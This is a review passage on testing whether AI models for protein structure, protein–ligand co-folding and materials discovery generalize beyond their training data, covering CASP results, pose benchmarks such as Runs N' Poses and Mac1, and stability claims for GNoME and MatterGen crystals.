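The sixteenth round, in 2024, drew 110 research groups and more than 128,000 submissions. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports its results on 101 targets. The best scores for single proteins had barely changed since 2022, though there were fewer bad failures. Yuan and colleagues found that, for every target, at least one group had predicted the correct fold.

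Kryshtafovych and colleagues argue that for most single proteins the models now agree with experiment about as well as experimental error allows. The flat scores alone would not show this, because a method can stop improving well short of that limit. But the claim has some independent support. Yuan and colleagues found that models agreed less well with measured structures that broke more chemical rules, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from the measurements. One assessor also used the models to suggest improvements to three of the measured cryo-EM structures.

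The argument is weaker for large proteins. CASP splits some proteins into parts and scores each part separately. The best GDT_TS was below 90 for 21 of these parts, 18 of which came from targets of at least 500 amino acids. The lower scores are partly an effect of the measure, since a small error at a hinge in a long chain displaces everything beyond it.

### Complexes, and how to tell progress from easier targets

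In 2020, 31% of complexes had at least one successful model from any group. DeepMind then retrained AlphaFold2 on protein assemblies, and in 2022 the figure rose to 90%, or 37 of 41 targets. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, assessed predictions for the 40 complexes in the 2024 round and found more modest progress. The median interface contact score was about 0.8, which is good but probably short of experimental accuracy.

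That 0.8 is for the best model submitted for each target, which the assessors identified after they knew the correct structure. A biologist studying a new protein can't select a model this way. Even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy, and for about half of the targets, most groups did not reach a DockQ of 0.5. Groups also had trouble identifying their own best models. The most successful group at this did so for only around 60% of targets.

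Rounds are difficult to compare because the targets change. Zhang and colleagues used ColabFold, a free server that runs AlphaFold2, as a baseline in both rounds. The table gives average DockQ scores for the models that groups ranked first.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary complexes, best group | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary complexes, ColabFold | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Antibody complexes, best group | 0.50 | 0.47 |
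| Antibody complexes, ColabFold | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On ordinary complexes, the best group and the baseline improved by the same amount, so easier targets may explain the gain. When Zhang and colleagues matched targets from the two rounds by difficulty, the average score of the best models rose from 0.67 to 0.72, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.29). A second method, which repeatedly sampled 2022 targets to match the difficulty of the 2024 set, gave stronger support for an improvement. Both methods measure difficulty with ColabFold as if it had not changed, but the 2024 version had newer databases and network weights. If the upgrade accounts for some of ColabFold's gain, the difficulty of the targets fell by less than the table suggests, and the competitors made more progress.

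On antibody complexes, the best score fell slightly in 2024, while the score of the baseline, ColabFold, fell sharply. The newer version of ColabFold should not have been worse than the old one, so the 2024 targets were almost certainly harder. A reader who saw only the best scores would have concluded that the field had gotten worse.

DeepMind did not compete in 2024, but it released AlphaFold3, its successor to AlphaFold2, as a web server at the start of the round, and Arne Elofsson of Stockholm University entered the server's predictions. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) found that AlphaFold3 was slightly better than AlphaFold2 on complexes, but the difference disappeared when groups ran AlphaFold2 thousands of times and chose among the results. Zhang and colleagues worry that the contest is turning into a competition of computing effort.

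### Antibodies

Antibodies are immune proteins that bind to foreign molecules. An animal can develop a new antibody within weeks of an infection, so the antibody and its target have no long shared history, and a sequence alignment contains no record of them changing together. If AlphaFold's success with complexes depends on coevolution, it should do badly at predicting how antibodies bind to their targets.

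Predictions for complexes involving antibodies were mostly less accurate in 2024. Eight of the 40 complexes that year included an antibody or a nanobody, a small antibody fragment of a kind that llamas and their relatives produce. For each target, Zhang and colleagues list the 95th percentile of the DockQ scores, which describes what the better models achieved. The median of these figures is about 0.23 for the eight complexes with antibodies and about 0.72 for the other 32. The antibody results vary widely, with two targets near 0.9 and five at 0.25 or below, so a lack of coevolution makes a good prediction less likely but doesn't rule it out.

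Two other complexes each paired a viral protein with a human one. These pairs too should have had little shared evolutionary history, but the better models did moderately well, with DockQ scores between 0.5 and 0.7. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the viral proteins bound to known binding sites on the human proteins. If so, structures of other complexes could have guided the models even without coevolution.

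One group did far better than the rest on antibodies, with a success rate of over 60%. It used docking, a traditional method in which a computer tries many ways of fitting two shapes together and estimates the energy of each. *Modeling Protein–Protein and Protein–Ligand Interactions by the ClusPro Team in CASP16* reports a DockQ of 0.827 for a llama nanobody bound to human haemoglobin, compared with a 95th percentile of 0.20. Zhang and colleagues later generated 5,000 AlphaFold3 models for each antibody target and picked the one with the highest confidence score. The docking group still did better, so extra sampling of AlphaFold3 does not explain its lead.

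It is less clear how much the physics contributed. Zhang and colleagues stress that the group did not rely on AlphaFold as its main framework. But by the group's own account, versions of AlphaFold generated some of the candidate arrangements for these targets, and AlphaFold2 refined and rescored all of them. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say the contribution of the traditional part is unclear, and eight targets are too few to determine it.

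### RNA and molecules with more than one shape

RNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, and many RNA molecules fold into definite shapes, as proteins do. CASP added an RNA category in 2022 in the hope that deep learning would repeat its success with proteins. In 2024 the category had 42 targets, and almost every prediction was poor unless a related structure was available as a template. The best deep learning methods were no better than traditional ones, and the most successful group combined both. The predictions usually included the standard pairings between units, which form RNA's double helices, but missed most of the unusual pairings that help hold the rest of the shape together. In one example, the closest prediction had none of the six unusual pairs in the measured structure and included one that was not there.

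Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely cause is a shortage of training data. The Protein Data Bank gained only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. But RNA also has different chemistry from protein and might be inherently harder to predict, and results from one contest can't show which explanation is right. The results do show that blind tests are useful for checking claims about what AI models can do. According to CASP, people had claimed earlier that deep learning had solved the structure of nucleic acids (RNA and DNA).

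Competitors also struggled with molecules that switch between shapes. In 2024, the organisers asked for two or more shapes for each of ten targets. The assessors counted five partial successes, all for targets with partial templates, and only one included an accurate model of a shape that nobody had seen before. Even that target had distant relatives with known structures in the same state. The spike protein of an arenavirus has an open and a closed form, and teams knew there were two forms to predict but mostly submitted the open one twice. For a short flexible linker between two parts of a bacterial protein, none of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of experimental data on how it moves.

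### The 2026 round

The organisers saw a plateau in the 2024 results and designed the seventeenth round around the weak points. They asked laboratories for antibody complexes, RNA and DNA without known relatives, molecules that take several shapes, proteins that are very large or have few relatives, and drug-like molecules bound to proteins. As a rough guide, they said a target is probably not hard enough if AlphaFold3 can model it well. Partway through the season, CASP (2026) counted 269 registered groups. By then the organisers had released 31 protein targets, 35 RNA targets and 5 that mixed proteins with RNA or DNA.

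This choice of targets makes the test more informative about generalization but complicates comparisons. Average scores could fall even if every method had improved. Targets that laboratories pick because AlphaFold3 fails on them will also make AlphaFold3 look worse than rivals that are no better overall. A fair comparison would need some targets that laboratories did not pick for this reason.

CASP held its conference in Rome at the end of November 2026. A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin took several first places, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The team came first in predicting single proteins, antibody and other immune complexes, protein complexes overall, and the number of copies of each chain in a complex. These placings come from the team's side and include no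 accuracy scores, so they show that the team beat its rivals but not whether anyone is close to solving antibody complex prediction.

The winning team's system gathers additional evolutionary information, runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects among the candidates. This is close to the approach that worked in 2022 and 2024. The round was designed to find weaknesses in methods that depend on evolutionary relatives, but the team still put effort into finding more relatives.

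### What the relatives contribute

A good CASP result is strong evidence that a model did not retrieve the answer, because the target structure was not public. This holds even if competitors use the whole internet, as long as the laboratory that determined the structure keeps it confidential.

It is harder to rule out that predictors succeed by copying near neighbours, because the Protein Data Bank contains relatives of many targets. If they succeeded only by copying, accuracy should depend heavily on whether a template exists. It does for RNA, but for single proteins Yuan and colleagues found no significant link between template availability and model quality. Most models also got the overall arrangement of one 2024 target, a long human protein filament, wrong even though the archive held several close relatives that shared more than half their sequence with it.

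The finding about single proteins is limited because Yuan and colleagues looked for templates with a standard search program, which compares sequences and can miss a distant relative with a similar shape. A network trained on the whole archive might have learned that shape anyway. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* says the success is mainly for proteins with at least distant relatives of known structure, and advises caution with truly novel ones. Proteins unrelated to anything in the archive would be the best test, but CASP has had few of them.

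Alignments also affect accuracy, though the 2024 reports differ on how much. Yuan and colleagues found that single proteins with more diverse alignments tended to get better models, while Kryshtafovych and colleagues called the effect minor and noted that very few targets had sparse alignments. The effect is clearer for complexes, where Zhang and colleagues found that alignment diversity significantly affected how accurately models predicted the contacts between chains, especially when the chains were different proteins. When the organisers withheld the number of copies of each chain, many groups predicted it correctly for about 70% of targets, usually by looking at related complexes.

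Using an alignment is fair. The relatives' sequences are public, but their shapes may be unknown, so the network still has to infer a structure from the way the sequences vary. A network that does this for a new family of proteins has generalized. However, it may have learned to interpret evolutionary records, which would be of little use for a protein that has none.

Searching databases can greatly improve a general-purpose AI's structure predictions. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested 12 coding agents, language models that write and run their own programs, on targets from the 2024 round. The agents had a fixed amount of time and could not use other neural networks such as AlphaFold. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had a mean GDT_TS of 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1, close to chance, when it could not.

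This was a retrodiction, since the 2024 structures were public by the time of the test. The agent may therefore have recalled some of them, but its low score without databases makes it unlikely that it remembered many. The experiment removed sequences and structures together, so the overall drop does not show which mattered more. The results by target suggest that structures did. With the databases, agents came close to AlphaFold3 on targets with close templates, but scored less than half as much as AlphaFold3 where the search found no template.

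The gap is also evidence about AlphaFold3, which was already available when the 2024 round began and so could not have learned the answers from the published structures. On targets where the agents had no template to copy, AlphaFold3 did more than twice as well as the agents. Its training must have given it something that a capable programmer with the same databases could not easily reproduce in the time allowed, perhaps a better way of using alignments, memorized shapes too distantly related for the search to find, or something learned about how chains fold.

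### Whether the networks have learned physics

In principle, the forces between atoms determine how a protein chain folds, and related sequences only provide hints. A predictor that had learned those forces should also work on sequences that evolution never produced. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier findings that AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 can accurately predict the structures of a small fraction of natural proteins without an alignment of related sequences, and take this as a sign that the networks have learned some physical and chemical rules. It could also mean that the networks recognize familiar shapes from a single sequence. In the 2022 round, several groups correctly predicted that a single mutation would make two copies of a protein exchange parts, which nobody had seen that protein do before. This is harder to explain by resemblance to known structures, though it is only one case.

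The failures in 2024 suggest that any such knowledge is incomplete. Earlier studies had found that AlphaFold2 often predicts nearly the same shape for a protein that has been mutated or shortened. One target in 2024 was a piece of a bird virus protein that the laboratory had cut at unnatural points. In the measured structure, a segment near one end had folded back and joined a sheet. Most predictions showed that segment as an extended helix, much as AlphaFold3 predicted for the full-length protein. Yuan and colleagues think that the cut changed the shape and that the networks' predictions did not reflect the change. A study of similar proteins from related viruses found a large change in shape after a similar cut, which supports their explanation.

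A few groups got this target right, including one that generated very large numbers of varied models. Four of its five submissions resembled the measured structure. AlphaFold-type networks can therefore produce the correct shape, though they rarely do so by default. The organisers later gave every team about 8,000 models for each target, and another group found the correct shape among the models for this one.

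Other errors look like a bias toward typical proteins. Predicted structures of a bacterial enzyme had long, straight helices where the real ones were slightly bent. A related protein in the same contest lacked these bends, so its sequence and those of other relatives may have led the networks to predict straight helices. Predicted structures also tended to be too compact. The measured structure of a protein from the bacterium that causes Lyme disease has a large hollow in the middle, which may trap the molecules the protein cuts up, and most predictions lacked it.

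AlphaFold3 and ColabFold also tended to predict a bent shape for a long tail fibre from a virus that infects bacteria. One team knew from biology that such fibres are usually straight, so it modelled the fibre in three overlapping segments and joined them into a straight whole, which was correct.

Scores based on explicit physics can also be poor guides to which structure is better. In Dream-Folding-Bench, agents could score a structure's physical plausibility with Rosetta, a long-established modelling program, or with a traditional force field, which is a set of equations for the forces between atoms. When Zheng used these scores to choose the better of two attempts by the same agent, the choices were barely better than random. Choosing by AlphaFold2's confidence estimates worked much better in the 2024 contest, where it typically yielded a model almost as good as the best of about 8,000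 for a single protein. A network can evidently learn to recognize a good structure without calculating its energy from known forces, but this ability may not extend to proteins unlike those it trained on.

CASP has mostly tested natural proteins, for which knowledge of physics and knowledge of evolutionary patterns usually lead to the same prediction. Mutated and truncated proteins would better distinguish the two kinds of knowledge, because a small change to a protein's sequence can alter its shape without changing which proteins it is related to. The assessors of single proteins suggested in their CASP slides that future rounds could focus on such cases.

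## Drug molecules in protein pockets, where new test cases resemble old ones

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein, usually in a surface hollow called a pocket. Chemists want to know how a molecule will sit in its pocket before they spend weeks making it. AI models can now predict this, and researchers mostly test them with a time split. But laboratories often publish structures that closely resemble earlier ones, so a model could get a new structure right by copying an old one. Several teams have tried to find out how often this happens by measuring how similar each test structure is to the training data.

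### Co-folding and the 2 Å rule

A molecule that binds to a protein is a *ligand*, and its position, orientation and shape in the pocket make up its *pose*. Traditional docking starts from a known protein structure and fits the ligand to it. *Co-folding* starts from the protein's amino acid sequence and the ligand's chemical structure, and predicts the positions of all the atoms in both together. AlphaFold3 works this way, as do similar models, including Chai-1, Protenix and the Boltz series. Each run involves some randomness, so testers commonly generate 25 structures per target.

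The usual measure of error is the root-mean-square deviation, or RMSD. The tester lines up the predicted and measured pockets, finds how far each ligand atom is from its true position, squares these distances, averages them and takes the square root. By convention, a pose with an RMSD below 2 ångströms (Å) is a success. A pose of a four-atom ligand with errors of 1, 1, 1 and 3 Å would have an RMSD of 1.7 Å and pass, but if the last error were 4 Å, the RMSD would rise to 2.2 Å and the pose would fail.

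The 2 Å rule is lenient for drug design. *Pearl* (2025), a report on a newer co-folding model, notes that many poses within 2 Å miss important contacts with the protein. A ligand can also pass when the model has built the pocket around it wrongly, so some researchers add the condition that the distances between the ligand and nearby protein atoms be about right.

### Sorting a test by similarity

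Runs N' Poses is a test set of 2,600 protein–ligand structures that laboratories released between October 2021 and January 2025. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) built the set and first tested it on AlphaFold3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1, whose training cutoff came before those releases. Under the two-part success rule, 8.3% of all predictions met the RMSD condition but failed the one on contacts.

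They then measured how closely each test structure resembled anything in the training data. Their score is the share of the pocket that lines up with a pocket in a training structure, multiplied by how well the two ligands overlap in volume and chemical features when laid over each other. If 90% of the pocket lines up and the ligands overlap by 0.5, the similarity is 45 out of 100. Each test structure gets the score of its closest match.

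All four models did worse as similarity fell. In *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, Walters describes the decline as almost linear and says accuracy is noticeably below the commonly reported 80–90% once similarity drops under 80. This decline is hard to see in the overall averages because most new structures resemble old ones. Three-quarters of the ligands in Runs N' Poses scored above 50 for similarity, as did 87% of the structures in PoseBusters, an older test set that developers often cite.

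In *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026) show how large the drop is. They ran several models on a general set of 526 protein–ligand pairs and on the 90 ligands in the lowest similarity bin (0 to 20) of Runs N' Poses.

| Model | Success on the general set | Success in the lowest bin |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold3 | 61% | 29% |
| ESMFold2 | 64% | 28% |
| Protenix | 63% | 21% |

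The lowest bin is too small to rank the models. AlphaFold3 leads ESMFold2 there by one ligand, and the margin of error on each figure is about 9 percentage points. This kind of test generally has too few cases in the lowest bin. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page, which hosts a version without the most common ligands, lists 76 structures in the lowest bin and 477 in the highest.

The similarity score uses the true pose, so a ligand that binds in an unusual way automatically counts as dissimilar, and unusual poses may be hard for any method. Škrinjar and colleagues checked this by docking each ligand back into its own measured pocket. Docking did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar cases are not harder for a physics-based method that already has the right pocket shape. Having that shape is a big advantage, however, and the unfamiliar cases may still be harder without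 it if their proteins change shape more when the ligand binds.

Another baseline copied the answer from the training data. The researchers took the most similar training structure, modelled the test protein on it and laid the new ligand over the old one. When the test case closely resembled the training structure, this baseline came close to AlphaFold3's success rate, judged by RMSD alone. It had an advantage, because the researchers chose the training structure by comparing it with the true answer. Even so, the result shows that copying from similar training structures could account for much of AlphaFold3's accuracy on familiar cases.

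Boltz-2 trained on structures published up to June 2023, including more than 25,000 archive entries that were not available to Boltz-1. The extra data moved many test cases into the higher similarity bins, but at a given level of similarity Boltz-2 did not clearly outperform Boltz-1.

Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models "largely memorize ligand poses". Some errors look like copying. For one ligand, all the models built a chemical group as the mirror image of the one specified in the input, perhaps because a similar training ligand had that arrangement. But the models usually got the pocket roughly right, even in the lower-similarity bins, and they did better on types of ligand that appear in many different proteins in the archive. This suggests that they can learn how a molecule binds if it appears in enough different proteins in the training data, though most drug-like molecules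 appear in only a few.

Runs N' Poses also has the usual weakness of a time split. Reviewers of the preprint *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (2025) pointed out that AlphaFold3's developers had chosen among versions of the model using structures from October 2021 to January 2023. Some of these structures may also be in the test. Any overlap would tend to raise AlphaFold3's score, so it does not explain the low results.

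The same dependence on familiar examples appears with other kinds of molecule. Antibodies were a weak point in CASP. *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* reports that AlphaFold3 was significantly more accurate when its training data contained a similar complex. *The LiPP Benchmark Set for Modeling Lipid–Protein Complexes* reports that AlphaFold3 had a success rate of 47% on 36 unseen complexes of proteins with fats and related molecules, compared with up to 80.5% on PoseBusters.

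### Newer models on unfamiliar cases

Pearl's developers trained it partly on artificial structures, generated with physics-based methods, to make up for the shortage of data. They tested it on Runs N' Poses and on 111 structures from company drug programmes, which they describe as unlike the public training data. A prediction succeeded if the best of five poses was physically plausible and within 2 Å of the experimental structure. Pearl succeeded on 85% of Runs N' Poses and 62% of the company structures, compared with 74% and 37% for Boltz-1x, an older model.

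The smaller drop suggests that Pearl generalizes better than Boltz-1x, and a smaller version of Pearl improved steadily as the share of artificial data rose. But the company structures were private, so outsiders cannot check how unfamiliar they were. *Pearl* also traces several of the model's remaining errors to memorized training structures.

The largest reported gain is from Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug design company that grew out of Google DeepMind. It announced that its system IsoDDE had more than doubled AlphaFold3's accuracy in the lowest bin of Runs N' Poses. According to Clinical Laboratory International, IsoDDE scored 50% and AlphaFold3 23.3%. Jang and colleagues reported 29% for AlphaFold3, so its score varies somewhat between runs or set-ups, but not by enough to account for the difference.

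What IsoDDE trained on is less clear. The similarity bins are based on public structures up to September 2021. If IsoDDE also trained on drug companies' private structures, a case in the lowest-similarity bin may closely resemble a training example that outsiders can't see. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* quotes Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, who raised this possibility. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential, because his team is seeing gains without it.

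### Hundreds of ligands in one pocket

CASP's 2024 round tested predictions against unpublished structures from pharmaceutical companies. AlphaFold3's median error on these was just over 1 Å, which is very good. But Škrinjar and colleagues caution that there were few targets and that the public archive held structures very similar to them. Methods that copied from those archived structures often matched AlphaFold3 on particular proteins.

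CASP also tested whether teams could rank ligands by affinity, or how strongly they bind. The best ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.42, which, if there are no ties, means that 71% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Rankings did not improve when the organisers supplied the measured structures, so errors in the predicted poses were not the main obstacle, and a good pose does not guarantee that a model can tell which ligand binds best. Isomorphic Labs says that IsoDDE beats other deep learning methods on the CASP affinity data, but it made this comparison after the answers were public.

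The results in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) seem to contradict Runs N' Poses. The researchers were developing antiviral drugs against Mac1, part of a protein in the virus that causes COVID-19, and had measured structures for about 1,000 molecules bound to it. They had never disclosed 551 of these structures, and 489 of those were clear enough to use as a test.

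AlphaFold3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å, Boltz-2 placed 53%, and the docking program DOCK3.7 placed 40%. The researchers found no meaningful link between AlphaFold3's error on a ligand and that ligand's chemical similarity to the closest Mac1 ligand in the training data. AlphaFold3 placed some ligands within 1 Å even though they had little in common with any Mac1 ligand it was trained on.

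These results are compatible with Runs N' Poses because it covers many pockets, while the Mac1 ligands all bind in one. Up to 326 structures of Mac1 with other ligands were also public before the models' cutoffs. Most of the new ligands belong to four chemical families, and many contain a purine, a double ring that resembles part of the molecule Mac1 naturally binds. A model that had learned where purines sit in this pocket could place a large share of the new ligands correctly.

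Kim and colleagues also measured similarity differently from Škrinjar and colleagues. They compared the ligands' chemical structures, while Škrinjar and colleagues compared poses and pockets. Some ligands in Runs N' Poses had low chemical similarity to anything in the training data but sat in nearly the same pose and pocket as a training ligand. Judged by pose and pocket, many of the Mac1 ligands would probably count as familiar. The Mac1 study is good evidence that co-folding can handle new chemistry in a well-studied pocket, which is useful to a chemist improving a known series of molecules, but it provides little evidence about new pockets.

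Kim and colleagues' evaluation was mainly a time split, although they call it prospective. They already had the measured structures when they ran the models, so readers have to trust that those structures did not influence how they set up the test. One reviewer objected that docking results depend heavily on which protein structure the researcher supplies, and that the team had used only one of dozens available. The team defended its choice as reasonable, but docking's 40% might have been higher with a different structure.

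In other ways this was a better test than an ordinary time split. The structures had never been public, so they could not have been in the training data even if the reported training cutoff was wrong. The team told reviewers that they also kept the structures out of the public archive during peer review so that newer models could not train on them.

### Right pose, wrong protein

Unlike ordinary docking, co-folding lets the protein change shape to fit the ligand. In the Mac1 study, AlphaFold3 mostly failed to predict such changes. In 20 of the measured structures, a loop of the protein had swung open by about 8 Å, and AlphaFold3 predicted none of these openings. In another 19, part of the protein's backbone had twisted, and AlphaFold3 predicted four of these twists. It also predicted the twist for eight ligands that do not cause it. Contacts between neighbouring proteins in the crystal may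 have helped to hold some of these shapes, in which case the models could not have predicted them from the input.

AlphaFold3 often placed the ligand correctly even when it got the protein's shape wrong. The researchers suspect that the models rely on a few familiar contacts, such as those of the purine ring, instead of computing how the whole complex fits together. In their replies, they call this interpretation "somewhat unsettling".

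Matthew Masters and colleagues tested this idea more directly by altering pockets so that the ligand should no longer fit. According to Walters, they replaced every amino acid within 3.5 Å of the ligand in three proteins. In one version they used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold the ligand. In another they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and crowds the pocket. In a third they replaced each amino acid with a chemically dissimilar one. They then had AlphaFold3 predict each complex again. The table gives the ligand's distance from its position in the original structure, as an RMSD in ångströms.

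| Protein and ligand | Unaltered | Glycine | Phenylalanine | Dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FtsE with ATP | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| CYP109B4 with heme | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Lipid transfer protein with palmitate | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The ligands barely moved. A model that had learned the forces between atoms should have changed its predictions much more when the contacts were lost or the space was filled. AlphaFold3 probably identified the protein from the rest of its sequence and put the ligand where it usually goes.

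The test was small and used an early version of AlphaFold3. It was also somewhat unfair, because a co-folding model has to place the ligand somewhere even if it does not bind. The model can still assign low confidence to the pose, but Kim and colleagues write that high-confidence poses appeared in the altered-pocket research even where the interactions were physically impossible.

Models can also place a drug in the wrong pocket because that pocket appears often in their training data. Some drugs bind at an allosteric site, away from a protein's main pocket. Eva Nittinger and colleagues at AstraZeneca chose 16 cases where experiments had shown one ligand in the main pocket and another at an allosteric site of the same protein. When Walters repeated the study with Boltz-1, the model placed most of the main-pocket ligands correctly but missed most of the allosteric ones by more than 10 Å. The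 models often put these ligands in the main pocket. They had probably trained on these structures, which all dated from before 2021, but still made these errors, apparently because so many other training examples had ligands in the main pocket.

### Which predictions to trust

A chemist working on a new protein has no measured structure to compare with the prediction, and can't calculate the similarity score from Runs N' Poses without the true pose. Co-folding models output confidence scores, but Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) found in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* that these are a poor way to choose among a model's 25 poses. Across seven models, the pose with the highest confidence was correct 60.4% of the time and a random one 58.6%. For about three-quarters of targets, the 25 poses were either all correct or all wrong, so the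 choice made no difference.

They found that agreement among the poses is a better guide. To score agreement, they measure the distance from each pose to its three nearest neighbours, counting anything beyond 2 Å as 2 Å. They divide each distance by 2 Å, average the results and subtract the average from 1. If every pose's three nearest neighbours were 0.4 Å away, the score would be 0.8. When one correct and one incorrect prediction were picked at random, the correct one had the higher agreement score 87% of the time and the higher model confidence 76% of the time.

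Agreement among the 25 poses also predicted success better than similarity to the training data did, even when similarity was measured using the true pose. Whether a prediction is right therefore depends on more than familiarity. But all 25 poses can be wrong in the same way, and Broster and colleagues tested the score on Runs N' Poses, where most of the structures are familiar.

### Molecules that chemists made and tested

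All these tests use ligands that are known to bind. Early in a drug project, chemists have the harder task of finding a few binders among millions or billions of candidates. Kim and colleagues examined three earlier projects in which researchers had used docking to rank huge libraries and then tested whether hundreds of the molecules bound. The docking predictions were prospective, but the co-folding models scored the same molecules after the results were known.

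The table gives the probability that each method scores a randomly chosen binder above a randomly chosen non-binder. Guessing would give 50%.

| Target | Molecules tested (binders) | Docking | AlphaFold3 confidence | Boltz-2 affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ2 receptor | 506 (201) | 79% | 56% | 84% |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 (205) | 71% | 46% | 71% |
| AmpC, a bacterial enzyme | 1,293 (247) | 77% | 61% | 68% |

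AlphaFold3's confidence score was nearly useless for telling whether a molecule binds to two of the three targets. The same score had been fairly good at distinguishing right from wrong poses for Mac1, at 76%, so a score that judges poses well does not necessarily predict binding. AlphaFold3's developers did not design the score to predict binding, though.

Boltz-2, which does predict affinity, was about as good as docking overall, though docking is roughly 10,000 times faster. The comparison may favour docking, because docking had selected most of the molecules. It may also favour Boltz-2 on the two receptors, because those results came out in 2019 and 2021 and some of the measurements could have reached its training data. Boltz-2 did worse than docking on AmpC, whose results came out in 2025. Three targets are too few to say whether contamination explains the difference between AmpC and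 the receptors.

The Mac1 project also had binding measurements for 202 of its undisclosed ligands. Kim and colleagues found that Boltz-2's predictions correlated fairly well with these measurements (*r* = 0.6), but its average error was 1.19 units on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a tenfold difference in potency. Guessing the average measured value for every ligand would have given an error of 0.68. The error fell to 0.54 after the researchers adjusted the predictions with a straight-line fit to the measurements, but that correction requires measuring at least some of the ligands first. Boltz-2 was useful for ranking these molecules but not for predicting their potency.

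Walters argues that prospective challenges and real drug projects are probably the only reliable way to judge affinity predictions. In CACHE, a series of public prospective challenges, teams nominate molecules they expect to bind to a chosen protein, and the organisers then obtain and test them in the laboratory.

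## New materials claimed by GNoME, A-Lab and MatterGen

The organisers of CASP and CACHE choose the protein before anyone makes a prediction. When researchers use AI to look for new materials, the model often proposes a compound first, and a laboratory then tries to make it. This is a blind test if nobody has made the compound before, because there is no earlier result to look up. But if a chemist made it decades ago and the researchers don't recognise it, the model may only have repeated something from its training data.

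Critics have raised this objection to three projects. Google DeepMind's GNoME proposed hundreds of thousands of crystals. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried to make compounds known only from calculations. Microsoft's MatterGen designs crystals with properties the user specifies.

### Energy above the convex hull

A crystal is a pattern of atoms that repeats in three dimensions. Chemists call it stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds. They usually estimate the energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method for calculating how electrons behave in a material.

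Suppose two elements, A and B, form one known compound, AB. The pure elements have an energy of 0 by convention, and AB has an energy of −1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom. A chemist now proposes A₃B. The same atoms could instead form a mixture, half in AB and half in pure A, with an energy of −0.5 eV per atom. The *convex hull* is the lowest energy that known materials and their mixtures can reach at each composition. If DFT gives A₃B an energy of −0.45 eV per atom, it is 0.05 eV per atom above the hull and should tend to break down into the mixture. If DFT gives −0.6, A₃B is below the old hull, so the chemist predicts that it is stable and adds it to the hull.

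The hull includes only compounds that somebody has already considered, so a prediction of stability can become wrong when a new compound is added. In the example, A₇B with an energy of −0.28 would be stable at first, because the competing mixture has an energy of −0.25. After A₃B is added to the hull at −0.6, a mixture of A and A₃B has an energy of −0.30, so A₇B is no longer stable.

Researchers also use different cutoffs for stability. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025), the MatterGen paper, counts structures up to 0.1 eV per atom above the hull as stable. By that rule, 75% of MatterGen's structures were stable, but only 3% were below the hull. A loose cutoff is defensible because chemists have made many compounds that DFT places slightly above the hull, but it also includes more structures that nobody will be able to make.

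### Two elements on one site

A DFT calculation needs a definite element at each position, which many real crystals do not have. In a crystal of mixed sodium chloride and potassium chloride, sodium and potassium atoms are scattered at random over the same set of positions, which is called *site disorder*. The two elements can mix in any proportion, and chemists call such a continuous range of compositions a *solid solution*. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) records most of the inorganic crystals whose structures people have measured. *Learning Properties of Ordered and Disordered Materials from Multi-fidelity Data* (2020) reports that more than 120,000 of the ICSD's roughly 200,000 entries were disordered.

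Researchers usually calculate the energy of a disordered crystal by assigning its atoms to fixed places in a larger repeating unit. This ordered version has less symmetry than the real crystal. A program that compares structures may therefore find no match for it in a database and label it new.

Heat usually favours the disordered form. The stable form at a given temperature is the one with the lowest free energy. If two elements share a set of sites equally and at random, the disorder lowers the crystal's free energy by *kT* ln 2 per site, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 1,000°C, a typical temperature for making such compounds, this is about 0.08 eV per site, so the ordered form is stable only if ordering saves more energy than that. The DFT calculations in these projects describe crystals at absolute zero, where this term is zero and even a tiny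 saving makes the ordered form stable.

*Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) discusses TbSmSeO₂, a crystal predicted by GNoME. The prediction puts terbium and samarium on separate sites, although their ions have the same charge and nearly the same size (radii of 0.92 and 0.96 ångströms). The two elements would almost certainly mix across those sites, giving the crystal the same structure as a known lanthanum compound, La₂SeO₂.

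### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

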